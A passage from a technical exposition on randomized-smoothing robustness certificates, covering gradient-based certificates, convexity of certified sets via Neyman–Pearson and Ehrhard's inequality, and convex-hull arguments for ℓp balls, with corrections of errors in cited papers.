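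## Why does the set stay convex when the gradient is also used?

This section assumes Gaussian noise. The noisy copies that give the top-class probability p also show how p changes as the input moves. A certificate that uses this information covers more perturbations, but the larger set may not be convex. All the derivatives of p at one input together determine p everywhere, so a certificate that used all of them would recover the true region, which can have a hole, as the slab example showed. For some classifiers, convexity must therefore fail at some point between using p alone and using all its derivatives. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the set is still convex when the certificate uses p and its gradient.

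### Classifiers that match the measurements

The gradient of p at x is a vector G of d numbers. It points in the direction in which p rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. Differentiating the Gaussian density gives a formula that works even though f itself jumps from one class to another:

G = (1/σ²) · E[ ε · 1(f(x + ε) = A) ].

We compute G by taking the noise vector of each copy that f labels A and zero for every other copy, averaging these vectors, and dividing by σ². If the copies labelled A lie evenly around x, their noise vectors cancel and G is zero. If they lie mostly on one side, G points toward that side. For now, we assume that we know p and G exactly.

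The first section defines the certified set as the intersection of the safe sets of all classifiers that match the measurements at x. This definition works for any list of measurements, and Mohapatra and colleagues add G to the list. As before, let L(δ) be the lowest probability of A at x + δ among the matching classifiers. The certified set then consists of the perturbations with L(δ) > ½.

Also measuring the gradient can only rule classifiers out, so L cannot fall and the certified set cannot shrink. But a convex set may not be convex after it grows, so to show that this one is, we need to know which classifier attains the minimum.

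### The worst-case classifier with a gradient constraint

As in the previous section, x is at the origin, q is the noise density and h(y) is the probability that f returns A at y. The measurements say that

∫ h(y) q(y) dy = p and ∫ y h(y) q(y) dy = σ²G.

The probability of A at the perturbed input is ∫ h(y) ρ(y) q(y) dy, where ρ is the density ratio from the first section,

ρ(y) = exp( δ·y/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

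We want the h that minimizes this integral. Both the integral and the measurements are linear in h, so this is a linear program with one unknown for each point y.

Choose a vector a and a number b, and let h* return A exactly where

ρ(y) ≤ a·y + b.

Compare h* with any other h that matches the measurements. The quantity ρ(y) − a·y − b is negative or zero where h* returns A and positive everywhere else, so no choice of h makes its integral smaller:

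∫ h [ρ − a·y − b] q dy ≥ ∫ h* [ρ − a·y − b] q dy.

If h* also matches the measurements, the terms with a and b add up to σ²a·G + bp on both sides and cancel. This leaves ∫ hρq ≥ ∫ h*ρq, so h* is the worst case.

This is the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma. When p was the only measurement, the right side of the condition was a constant threshold, and the worst-case classifier returned A on a half-space. Adding the gradient makes the threshold vary linearly with position. In the knapsack picture, each point now has a pull in some direction as well as a weight, and the contents of the bag must have the right total of each.

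The argument assumes that some a and b make h* match the measurements. Dantzig and Wald (1951), in *On the Fundamental Lemma of Neyman and Pearson*, credit Neyman and Pearson with the lemma for several constraints. They note that the original left open whether a best set always exists and whether it must have this form, and they answer both questions, the second under a mild restriction. Mohapatra and colleagues cite *A Generalization of the Neyman-Pearson Fundamental Lemma* (Chernoff and Scheffe, 1952) and give a short proof that a classifier of this form is optimal, but they do not show that suitable a and b exist.

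A theorem in Lehmann's *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* (1959) fills the gap. It guarantees the multipliers whenever the measured values lie strictly inside the set of values that some classifier can produce. For a given p, the gradient can have any direction and any length up to

‖G‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density. So the theorem covers every case except a gradient of exactly the maximum length. In that case only one classifier matches, as we will see below, and there is nothing to minimize.

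The vector a has d entries, but at most two of them differ from zero. Divide all distances by σ, let z₁ be the coordinate along δ, and let z₂ be the coordinate along the part of G perpendicular to δ. In every remaining direction G has no component, so the copies labelled A must balance around x, and a non-zero entry of a would tip them to one side. Write r for ‖δ‖/σ. After absorbing a constant factor into the multipliers, the worst-case classifier returns A where

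e^(r z₁) ≤ a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + b.

When a₂ is positive, this is the same as z₂ ≥ −c(z₁), with c(z) = c₀ + c₁z + c₂e^(rz). Since z₂ is a standard normal variable, it exceeds −c with probability Φ(c). Theorem 3 of Mohapatra and colleagues uses this to turn the d-dimensional problem into three equations for c₀, c₁ and c₂:

- ∫ φ(z) Φ(c(z)) dz = p;
- ∫ φ(z) z Φ(c(z)) dz = σ times the component of G along δ;
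- ∫ φ(z) φ(c(z)) dz = σ times the length of the rest of G.

The lowest possible probability of A at x + δ is then ∫ φ(z − r) Φ(c(z)) dz. The dimension d no longer appears in these equations, so they are as easy to solve numerically for a photograph as for a point in the plane.

In practice, sampling gives bounds on the measurements instead of exact values. A lower bound on a measured quantity is enough if its multiplier is positive, because raising that quantity can only raise the minimum. The multipliers b and a₂ are positive in the cases that matter, but a₁ can have either sign. When a₁ is negative, Mohapatra and colleagues leave out the second equation. The resulting bound is still valid but may be lower than necessary.

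### Proposition 1, line by line

Mohapatra and colleagues state the convexity of the certified set as their Proposition 1. Its proof has three steps.

The worst-case classifier returns A on a convex set, the points y where ρ(y) − a·y − b is at most zero. The function ρ is convex because it is the exponential of a linear function, and subtracting a linear function and a constant leaves a convex function. The points where a convex function is at most zero form a convex set.

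The paper checks the convexity through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and prints it as

((δδᵀ + σ²I)/σ⁴) · ρ(y),

where I is the identity matrix. The identity term should not be there. Differentiating ρ twice gives (δδᵀ/σ⁴) · ρ(y). In a direction perpendicular to both δ and a, the function does not change at all, so its second derivative must be zero, whereas the printed matrix gives a positive value. The paper concludes that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the function curves upwards in every direction. The correct matrix is only positive semidefinite: the function curves upwards along δ and is straight in all directions perpendicular to δ. Convexity requires no more than this, so the proposition stands.

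The smoothed version of this classifier is quasi-concave by Prékopa's theorem, as in the previous section, because the region labelled A is convex and the noise is log-concave.

**The minimum of these functions is quasi-concave.** The first two steps do not yet describe L, because the worst-case classifier changes with δ. The matching classifiers that return A on a convex set form a family that is the same for every δ. The minimum over this family cannot be lower than L(δ), which is the minimum over all matching classifiers, and it cannot be higher, because the family contains the worst-case classifier for δ. So L is the minimum of a fixed collection of quasi-concave functions. The set where L exceeds ½ is the intersection of the sets where each function exceeds ½, and an intersection of convex sets is convex.

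The set is also convex if we know only a range for p and G. A perturbation is then safe only if it is safe for every pair of values in the range, so the set is the intersection of the convex sets for each pair, which is convex.

The proof depends on the Gaussian density in two places. The ratio ρ is convex because it is the exponential of a linear function, and the threshold is linear because differentiating the Gaussian density multiplies it by a linear function. Both facts fail under Laplace noise, and the previous section's argument covers only certificates that use p alone, so neither argument establishes convexity for a certificate that combines Laplace noise with a gradient.

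### The shape of the set

With p alone, the certified set was a ball because p gives no information about direction, but the gradient does. By Theorem 3, L(δ) depends only on the length of δ and its angle to G, so the certified set is unchanged by any rotation that leaves G fixed. In three dimensions, it is a solid of revolution with the gradient as its axis.

By Proposition 2, the distance from x to the edge of the set never increases as the direction turns away from G. The worst-case classifier for a given δ returns A where z₂ is large enough, and z₂ grows towards the side that G points to. If δ turns slightly further from G and keeps its length, the centre of the noise moves towards smaller z₂, away from the region labelled A, so this classifier's probability of A falls. The minimum probability over all allowed classifiers at the new angle is at least as low as this reduced value.

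The certified region therefore extends the shortest distance directly opposite the gradient, and that distance is the certified ℓ2 radius. Mohapatra and colleagues also use the two propositions to obtain radii for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, and for perturbations confined to a subspace, such as a single colour channel.

### From a ball to a half-space

For a perturbation directly against the gradient, z₂ drops out and the worst-case classifier returns A where e^(r z₁) ≤ a₁z₁ + b. A straight line lies above an exponential curve on a single interval, so f returns A on a slab between two parallel boundaries, w₂ ≤ z₁ ≤ w₁, and another class on both sides. Corollary 3.1 determines the boundaries and the radius R = σr from three equations:

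- Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p;
- φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ‖G‖;
- Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = ½.

The corollary as printed reverses the left side of the second equation, giving φ(w₂) − φ(w₁). This is a sign error, since the proof states the constraint correctly one line earlier. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) independently found the same ℓ2 certificate in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* and print it with the correct sign. They call it second-order because it follows from a bound on how sharply the smoothed probability can curve, but the certificate uses the same measurements.

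When σ = 1 and p = 0.841, the zeroth-order radius is 1.00. If the gradient is also zero, the slab must be symmetric about x, with boundaries 1.41 away on either side, because a standard normal variable falls between −1.41 and 1.41 with probability 0.841. Moving the input by 1.41 would centre the noise on one boundary, with half the noise beyond it. A little noise also falls beyond the opposite boundary, so the probability of A falls to one half slightly earlier, at 1.40. With a zero gradient, this distance is the same in every direction, so the certified set is a ball of radius 1.40.

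At the other extreme, let the gradient have its largest possible length, which is φ(1) = 0.242. Measure position along the gradient by a coordinate u, with x at u = 0. A linear classifier that returns A on the half-space u ≥ −1 has exactly these measurements. Let h be any other classifier that has them, and write 1_S for the function that is 1 on the half-space and 0 elsewhere. Since both classifiers have the same p and the same gradient,

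∫ (u + 1)(1_S − h) q dy = 0.

On the half-space, both u + 1 and 1_S − h are at least zero, and outside it both are at most zero. Their product is therefore never negative, so if its integral is zero, h equals 1_S almost everywhere. This determines the smoothed classifier completely. Its true region is the half-space u > −1, which is also the certified set by Proposition 3 of Mohapatra and colleagues.

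The table gives two cases in between, again with σ = 1 and p = 0.841. The same slab is the worst case in both directions along the axis, because a perturbation against the gradient moves toward the slab's nearer boundary and one along the gradient moves toward the farther boundary.

| Length of the gradient, as a share of the maximum | Distance certified against the gradient | Distance certified along the gradient |
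|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 1.16 | 1.78 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 2.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | unlimited |

The ℓ2 radius is the middle column, so it shrinks as the gradient gets longer, even though the set as a whole extends further. For a linear classifier, the gradient adds nothing to the ℓ2 radius, although the certified set grows from a ball to a half-space. The sign error in the printed equations also affects this radius, giving 1.78 instead of 1.16 at half the maximum gradient.

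A zero gradient helps less than one might expect. Levine and colleagues explain that the points labelled with other classes need not spread evenly around x, since two regions on opposite sides can balance each other. The radius is then close to the zeroth-order radius for a classifier with half as much probability on the other classes, which is Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2) for σ = 1. The gain is largest when the vote is close. For p = 0.6, a zero gradient raises the radius from 0.25 to 0.68, and for p = 0.99 only from 2.33 to 2.58.

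Levine and colleagues derive the ℓ2 radius without any statement about convexity. They fix a direction, average f over all the others and solve the resulting one-dimensional problem. This is enough for an ℓ2 ball, whose radius depends only on the shortest distance over all directions. Convexity matters for the rest of the set, and so for balls in other norms.

In the first section's two-ray example, the probability p alone certified the interval from 0.994 to 3.006 around the input 2. The gradient at 2 is 0.2375, almost 99% of the maximum for that p. Using the gradient extends the right end of the interval to about 5.20 but moves the left end only to 0.992. The true region also includes every point below about −0.93, but no convex certified set around 2 can include any of those points, because it would also have to include the hole in between.

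### Comparing the leading class with a runner-up

So far, we have required A's probability to stay above ½, but with three or more classes, A can be the most likely class with a lower probability. If we have also measured the probability and gradient of a second class B, we can ask how far the input can move before B might become more likely than A.

Let L_A(δ) be the lowest probability that A can have at x + δ, given its own measurements. For B we need the highest possible probability. Levine and colleagues point out that this requires no new theory, since an upper bound for B is one minus a lower bound for "any class except B". That combined class has probability 1 − p_B and gradient −G_B, so the same formulas apply. Write M_B(δ) for its lowest probability at x + δ. Then A certainly beats B if

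L_A(δ) > 1 − M_B(δ), or L_A(δ) + M_B(δ) > 1.

Both functions are quasi-concave by Proposition 1, but their sum may not be. Log-concavity would not guarantee a quasi-concave sum either, since the sum of two log-concave functions with well-separated peaks has two peaks. The following derivation uses a stronger property of Gaussian noise.

The property comes from an inequality that the mathematician Antoine Ehrhard proved for convex sets. The primary source is Ehrhard's *Symétrisation dans l'espace de Gauss* (1983). Let γ(K) be the probability that a standard Gaussian vector lands in K. For convex sets K and K′ and any t between 0 and 1,

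Φ⁻¹( γ((1 − t)K + tK′) ) ≥ (1 − t) Φ⁻¹(γ(K)) + t Φ⁻¹(γ(K′)).

Here (1 − t)K + tK′ is the set of all averages of a point of K and a point of K′ with weights 1 − t and t. As t goes from 0 to 1, this set changes gradually from K into K′. *Sharp Poincaré-type inequality for the Gaussian measure* (2016) restates the inequality as a concavity property, namely that Φ⁻¹ of the set's probability is a concave function of t when K and K′ are convex. Log-concavity, meaning that the logarithm of the probability is concave in t, is a weaker property, as the survey *On some inequalities for Gaussian measures* notes.

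Ehrhard's proof rearranged the sets step by step into simpler ones. Christer Borell later found a different proof that also covers nonconvex sets. *The Equality Cases of the Ehrhard-Borell Inequality* (Shenfeld and van Handel, 2017) describes Borell's proof, whose main step closely matches randomized smoothing. In this step, a convex set S is smoothed with Gaussian noise whose variance grows from zero. At each variance, we take Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability at an average of two points and subtract the average of its values at those points. This difference obeys an equation similar to the heat equation, so its minimum cannot fall below its starting value. The difference is nonnegative before smoothing because S is convex, so it stays nonnegative.

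For a certificate, K and K′ are two shifted copies of the same set. Set σ = 1, and let S be the convex region on which a worst-case classifier returns A. The probability of A at x + δ equals the probability that noise centred at x lands in S − δ, the set S moved by −δ. Because S is convex, averaging two of its shifted copies gives another shifted copy:

(1 − t)(S − δ₀) + t(S − δ₁) = S − ((1 − t)δ₀ + tδ₁).

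Ehrhard's inequality implies that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability is a concave function of δ. L_A is the minimum of such probabilities over a fixed family of classifiers. Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing and a minimum of concave functions is concave, Φ⁻¹(L_A(δ)) is concave. The same holds for Φ⁻¹(M_B(δ)).

Now apply Φ⁻¹ to both sides of L_A > 1 − M_B. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − s) = −Φ⁻¹(s), the condition becomes

Φ⁻¹(L_A(δ)) + Φ⁻¹(M_B(δ)) > 0.

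A sum of two concave functions is concave, so the perturbations that satisfy this condition form a convex set.

Without the gradients, L_A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖) and M_B is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B) − ‖δ‖). The condition then reduces to ‖δ‖ < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where the right-hand side is the multi-class radius of Cohen and colleagues for σ = 1. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.3, this radius is 0.39, compared with 0.25 for the test against ½. If the gradients are used and both are zero, the radius is 0.84 for the multi-class condition and 0.68 for the test against ½.

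Shenfeld and van Handel also determine when Ehrhard's inequality is an equality. For averages of two convex sets, each with probability strictly between 0 and 1, this happens only if the sets are identical or are parallel half-spaces facing the same way. So as the input moves in a straight line, Φ⁻¹ of the worst-case classifier's probability follows a straight line only if S is a half-space or the movement leaves S − δ unchanged. In all other cases with convex S, it curves downwards.

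With more than two classes, A must beat every rival, and testing only the runner-up is no longer enough. Levine and colleagues warn that a less likely class can have a higher upper bound if its gradient is larger. For example, with σ = 1 and at a distance of 0.5, a class with probability 0.25 and the largest possible gradient can reach a probability of 0.43, while a class with probability 0.3 and no gradient can reach only 0.36. The certified set is therefore the intersection of one convex set for each rival, so it remains convex.

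These bounds treat each class separately, and Levine and colleagues do not claim that their certificate is the largest possible. The worst case for A and the worst case for B might assign different labels to the same points, in which case no single classifier could produce both. An exact certificate would minimize the probability of A minus the probability of B over all classifiers that match both sets of measurements. Its certified set would contain the one derived here, but the same proof does not show that the exact set is convex.

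In the joint problem, the multipliers give two affine functions of position, ℓ_A for the measurements of A and ℓ_B for those of B. The worst-case classifier gives each point the label with the smallest value, where the values are ρ − ℓ_A for A, −ρ − ℓ_B for B, and zero for any other class. The region labelled A is still convex, because it is the intersection of the convex sets where ρ ≤ ℓ_A and where 2ρ ≤ ℓ_A − ℓ_B. The points not labelled B are those where ρ < −ℓ_B or 2ρ < ℓ_A − ℓ_B. This is a union of two convex sets, which need not be convex, so Ehrhard's inequality no longer gives the concavity that the proof needs for B.

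## How do a few certified points guarantee a whole ball?

A convex set that contains some points also contains their convex hull. This is most useful for a polytope, a convex solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. A polytope is the convex hull of its corners, or extreme points, so a convex certified set that contains the corners also contains the whole polytope. A few calculations can then replace checking infinitely many perturbations.

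Certifying the corners does not guarantee the whole ball if the certified set is not convex. Under the mixture noise described earlier, with a narrow and a wide Gaussian in each entry, the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) were safe but (½, ½) was not. That certified set contains all four corners of the ℓ1 ball of radius 1, but not the whole ball.

ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls are polytopes. An ℓ2 ball is not, because every point on its surface is an extreme point. To certify a round ball this way, we need a polytope or some other hull that contains it.

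### The worst corner

Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the first-order certificate for Gaussian noise has a convex certified set, and three of their corollaries apply the corner principle to it. The ℓ1 ball of radius R has 2d corners, each reached by changing a single entry by R or −R. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, so the ball has 6,144 corners. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube with 2ᵈ corners, which is a 925-digit number for the same image.

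It is enough to test the corner at the largest angle to the gradient G. All corners of a given ball lie at the same Euclidean distance from x, and by Proposition 2 the certified distance never increases as the direction turns away from G. So if that corner is in the certified set, all the others are too.

For the ℓ1 ball, the worst corner changes the entry where the gradient is largest in absolute value, in the direction that lowers p. The slope of p in that direction is −‖G‖∞. The ℓ1 radius R is the distance at which the guaranteed probability falls to ½. In Corollary 3.2, R comes from solving the three equations of Theorem 3 with this slope and with √(‖G‖₂² − ‖G‖∞²) as the length of the rest of the gradient.

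For the cube, the unit vector towards a corner has entries 1/√d or −1/√d. The worst corner has the opposite sign to the gradient in every entry, so the slope towards it is −‖G‖₁/√d. Corollary 3.3 again solves for the Euclidean distance R, but then gives R itself as the ℓ∞ radius. The proof contains the same error, describing the hull of the corners at distance R as an ℓ∞ ball of radius R. Each entry of these corners has size R/√d, so that is the correct radius.

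A linear classifier in the plane shows the difference. Put x at the origin, and let the boundary be perpendicular to (1, 1) and at distance 1 from x. The ℓ∞ ball around x first touches the boundary at its corner (−0.71, −0.71), so the ℓ∞ radius is 0.71. The corollary as printed gives 1, but (−1, −1) is 1.41 away from x, past the boundary. Mohapatra and colleagues do divide by √d elsewhere in the paper, when they convert an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius.

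Both corollaries need only norms of the gradient: ‖G‖₂ and ‖G‖∞ for the ℓ1 ball, ‖G‖₂ and ‖G‖₁ for the cube. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that measuring the whole vector accurately enough to be useful would take about ten billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image. ‖G‖₂ and ‖G‖∞ take far fewer, but ‖G‖₁ still takes many, because the error margin must hold for the slopes towards all corners of a ball at once. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of d for the 2d corners of the ℓ1 ball, but in proportion to d for the 2ᵈ corners of the cube. They call this impractical and, for the cube, mostly convert the ℓ2 radius instead.

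How much the gradient enlarges each certified ball depends on how the gradient is distributed over its entries. For a linear classifier in 3,072 dimensions with its boundary at distance 1 from x, p alone gives an ℓ1 radius of 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/√3072, or 0.018. Adding the gradient extends the certified set to the whole half-space. If the gradient is spread evenly over all entries, the ℓ1 radius rises to 55 and the ℓ∞ radius stays at 0.018. If it lies entirely on one entry, the ℓ1 radius stays at 1 and the ℓ∞ radius rises to 1.

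For other noise, symmetry can replace Proposition 2. If a certificate uses p alone and the noise entries are independent with the same symmetric distribution, then reordering the entries or flipping their signs can map any corner of the cube to any other without changing the noise distribution. Certifying one corner therefore certifies them all, and if the noise is also log-concave, the whole cube is certified. In the two-dimensional Laplace example, the certified set reached 0.98 in each entry along the diagonal, so the ℓ∞ radius is 0.98.

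### Perturbations confined to a subspace

An attacker may be able to change only part of the input, such as the red channel of a photograph, which makes up 1,024 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. More generally, the allowed perturbations may form any subspace S, and P_S G denotes the part of the gradient that lies in S. Corollary 3.4 covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls in a subspace, and its one-sentence proof refers back to the earlier arguments.

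When S consists of k of the d entries, those arguments do hold, because all corners of a ball in S are again equally far from x. The correct values are below, where R is the Euclidean distance from Theorem 3.

| Ball in S | Number of corners | Slope towards the worst point | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2k | −‖P_S G‖∞ | R |
| ℓ2 | none | −‖P_S G‖₂ | R |
| ℓ∞ | 2ᵏ | −‖P_S G‖₁/√k | R/√k |

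The printed corollary omits both factors of √k in the last row. Without them, it contradicts Corollary 3.3 when S is the whole space, and it can require an impossible slope. For example, if the gradient is spread evenly over the red channel and is zero elsewhere, ‖P_S G‖₁ is 32 times the gradient's length, but p cannot fall faster in any direction than it does directly against the gradient.

A subspace can also be tilted relative to the axes, like the line of uniform brightness changes, which add the same amount to every entry. An ℓ1 ball of radius r on this line is a segment whose ends are at Euclidean distance r/√d from x, not r. In other tilted subspaces, the corners of one ball can lie at different distances from x, so comparing their angles no longer identifies the worst corner.

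The ℓ2 formula is unaffected, since the direction in S at the largest angle to G is always −P_S G. The ℓ1 formula is also unaffected, but the proof is different and uses convexity again.

Suppose we have certified one perturbation δ* of length R that points at least partly against the gradient, and let −s be its component along the gradient, with s ≥ 0. The certified set then contains every perturbation δ of length at most R whose component along the gradient is at least −s:

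- If δ makes no larger an angle with G than δ* does, it is in the set by Proposition 2.
- If δ makes a larger angle, we use the fact that the certified set is symmetric around the gradient axis. It contains every rotation of δ* about that axis and so, by convexity, the flat disc that these rotations enclose. The ray from x through δ meets this disc at or beyond δ, so δ lies between two points of the set.

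Let δ be any perturbation in S of ℓ1 size at most R. Its Euclidean length is also at most R, and δ·G = δ·P_S G is at least −R‖P_S G‖∞. These are the two conditions δ must meet when δ* has the slope used in the corollary. The ℓ1 formula therefore holds for every subspace, although it can underestimate the radius. For example, if the gradient is zero, the certified set is an ℓ2 ball of radius R. The formula then certifies uniform brightness changes up to an ℓ1 size of R, but the set contains them up to an ℓ1 size of R√d.

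On the line of uniform brightness changes, dividing by √k in the ℓ∞ formula would certify far too much, because k is 1 but a perturbation of ℓ∞ size r still has Euclidean length r√d. Using √d instead of √k in both places makes the formula safe for any subspace, by the same argument as for ℓ1.

### The hull of two balls

The idea of extending a robustness guarantee to a convex hull is older than its use in randomized smoothing. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied an attacker who combines two kinds of perturbation by scaling one by β, the other by 1 − β, and adding them. When each kind comes from an ℓp ball, these mixtures form the convex hull of the union of the two balls. They proved that a linear classifier that withstands the perturbations in each ball separately also withstands every mixture.

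A linear or affine classifier with two classes returns A on a half-space. A half-space is convex, so if it contains both balls, it contains their convex hull. With more classes, the region for A is an intersection of half-spaces, which is also convex, so the same argument applies.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculated how much larger the hull is than the union. For any p ≥ 1, the ℓp size of a perturbation is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its absolute entries. (This p is an exponent, not the top-class probability.) Let a classifier be robust on an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞, neither of which contains the other. The largest ℓp ball inside the union of the two has radius

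( ε∞ᵖ + (ε₁ − ε∞)ᵖ/(d − 1)ᵖ⁻¹ )^(1/p).

The nearest points outside the union have one entry of size ε∞, just large enough to leave the cube, and spread the rest of the ℓ1 budget evenly over the other d − 1 entries. The largest ℓp ball inside the hull has radius

ε₁ / ( ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q )^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and q is the exponent for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dimension d appears only in the first formula. As d grows, the radius from the union shrinks towards ε∞, while the radius from the hull stays the same.

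Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, apply both formulas to the radii that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255. For the ℓ2 ball inside the union, the first formula gives

√( 0.0314² + 11.969²/3071 ) ≈ 0.218.

For the hull, ε₁/ε∞ is 382.5, so α = 0.5, and with q = 2 the radius is

12/√(382.5 − 0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.614.

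The paper gives 0.6178 for the hull, apparently by mistake, since its formula gives 0.6138. The usual target for ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which robustness on the hull guarantees but robustness on the union does not.

### Networks that are affine in pieces

A ReLU network is built from units that output a weighted sum of their inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. It divides the input space into polytopes, called linear regions, and is affine on each one. Croce and Hein measure how far x is from the boundary of its own region and from the decision boundaries that apply there. If neither an ℓ1 ball nor an ℓ∞ ball around x crosses any of these boundaries, their hull doesn't either, because each boundary is flat. The hull formula then gives a valid radius for every ℓp norm in between.

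They used this result to design a training method that pushes the boundaries away from the training images in both the ℓ1 and the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10 they aimed for radii of 2 in ℓ1, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 2/255 in ℓ∞. The union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.037, and their hull contains one of radius 0.125, so only the hull meets the ℓ2 target. With existing verification tools, they certified 35% of test images against all three balls at once. None of the other training methods they compared exceeded 2%. However, their network misclassified 47% of unperturbed images, compared with 23% for ordinary training.

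The proof does not extend beyond one linear region. Tramèr and Boneh describe a classification task in which some non-linear classifier can resist both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations but no classifier can resist their mixtures. In 2022 Croce and Hein conjectured that the hull is still a good guide for networks in practice. They tested this by fine-tuning a network against only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, varying the two radii so that the hull formula always predicted an ℓ2 radius of about 0.62, while the radius predicted from the union ranged from 0.13 to more than three times that. The measured ℓ2 robustness hardly changed, as the hull formula predicted. But these measurements come from failed attacks, so they do not prove that any single image is robust.

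### Why a smoothed classifier needs its own proof

A smoothed classifier is not piecewise affine, and the region where it is robust need not be convex. It can be robust on two balls without being robust on their convex hull. In the plane, consider the ℓ1 ball of radius 1.5 and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. Let f return A on these balls and within 0.05 of them, and B everywhere else, and smooth f with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01. The noise is so narrow that the smoothed classifier returns A throughout both balls. The point (1.25, 0.5) is in the hull, halfway between the corner (1.5, 0) of one ball and the corner (1, 1) of the other, but it is about 0.18 from the nearer ball, so the smoothed classifier returns B there.

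It is therefore not enough for a smoothed classifier to be robust on both balls. Both must also lie in one certified set that we know is convex, so they must be certified from the same measurements at the same input. (Certificates from different inputs raise separate problems, discussed later.) For the classifier just described, no certificate based on p and G at the centre could cover both balls, because its certified set would be convex and would have to include (1.25, 0.5), where the label changes.

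### Support functions

Croce and Hein's calculation is one case of a general method for fitting a ball into a hull. The support function of a set K gives, for each vector u, the largest value of u·z over z in K. When u has length 1, this value is how far K extends in the direction u. A closed convex set K contains a set T exactly when the support function of T never exceeds that of K. If some point of T were outside K, a flat boundary would separate it from K, and T would extend further than K in the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

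The support function of an ℓp ball of radius r is r‖u‖_q, with q as before. The support function of a hull of several sets is the largest of their support functions, because averaging points from different sets cannot raise u·z above its highest value among those points. To find the largest ℓp ball in a hull, we therefore look for the direction u that minimizes the hull's support function divided by ‖u‖_q.

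This gives a short derivation of the hull formula, which Croce and Hein prove by analysing the faces of the hull. The hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls has support function

max( ε₁‖u‖∞, ε∞‖u‖₁ ),

and r is the smallest value of this maximum divided by ‖u‖_q. Multiplying u by a constant does not change the quotient, so we can set the maximum to ε₁. No entry of u then exceeds 1 in size, and the sizes of the entries add up to at most ε₁/ε∞. Under these limits we want ‖u‖_q to be as large as possible. If two entries are strictly between 0 and 1, moving some of the smaller one to the larger one increases the sum of their q-th powers. The best u therefore has as many entries equal to 1 as the limit allows, plus one entry equal to the remainder α. The sum of the q-th powers is ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q, and dividing ε₁ by its q-th root gives the formula.

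The same method works for other pairs of norms. Suppose a convex certified set has an ℓ1 radius of 2 and an ℓ2 radius of 1, and we want the ℓ1.5 radius. We start with the union of the two balls in 3,072 dimensions. The perturbation with one entry equal to 1 and the other 3,071 equal to 1/3071 has ℓ1 size 2 and an ℓ2 size just above 1, so it is on the edge of the union. Its ℓ1.5 size is 1.012, so the union guarantees an ℓ1.5 radius between 1 and 1.012. This radius gets closer to 1 as the dimension grows.

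For the hull we use q = 3, since 1/1.5 + 1/3 = 1. The support function of the hull is max(2‖u‖∞, ‖u‖₂). Scale u so that this maximum is 1. Then no entry exceeds ½ and the squares add up to at most 1, so

‖u‖₃³ ≤ ‖u‖∞ · ‖u‖₂² ≤ ½.

A vector with four entries of ½ and zeros elsewhere reaches this limit. The ℓ1.5 radius of the hull is therefore 1/(½)^(1/3) = 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, in four or more dimensions.

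The perturbation that limited the union shows where the gain comes from. It is the average of (2, 0, 0, …), a corner of the ℓ1 ball, and a perturbation that spreads an ℓ1 size of 2 over the other 3,071 entries. The second perturbation has an ℓ2 size of only 0.036, so it could be much larger and still fit in the ℓ2 ball. So the average is well inside the hull, even though it is at the edge of the union.

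For an ℓ1 radius R₁ and an ℓ2 radius R₂, with R₁ between R₂ and √d·R₂, the same inequality guarantees for any p between 1 and 2 an ℓp radius of at least

R₁^(2/p − 1) · R₂^(2 − 2/p).

With R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, this is 1.52 for p = 1.25 and 1.10 for p = 1.75. For an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ ball, the corresponding expression is ε₁^(1/p) · ε∞^(1 − 1/p). When p = 2, this is √(ε₁ε∞). For the CIFAR-10 radii it gives 0.6136, almost the same as the exact value.

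### What a hull cannot add

Taking a hull never enlarges a convex certified set, because the set already contains every point of the hull. A direct calculation of the worst-case probability at any of those points would have certified it. In the example with radii 2 and 1, the certified set had an ℓ1.5 radius of at least 1.26 even before the hull was taken. The two reported radii described only part of the set, and the hull recovers some of the rest.

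The convex hull of the reported balls may recover only a little of the original certified set. With Gaussian noise and p alone, that set is an ℓ2 ball of radius R. Suppose a paper reports only its ℓ1 radius, R, and its ℓ∞ radius, which is 0.018R in 3,072 dimensions. The union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.025R, and their convex hull guarantees 0.13R.

A hull can add to the region already found when the calculation along a direction gives a distance that is valid but may fall short of the edge of the certified set. This happens in the first-order certificate when Mohapatra and colleagues leave out one of the three equations because its multiplier is negative. Since the exact set is convex, the hull of all the points found this way is still safe, and it can extend further in that direction than the calculated distance.

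## How much larger are the guarantees in practice?

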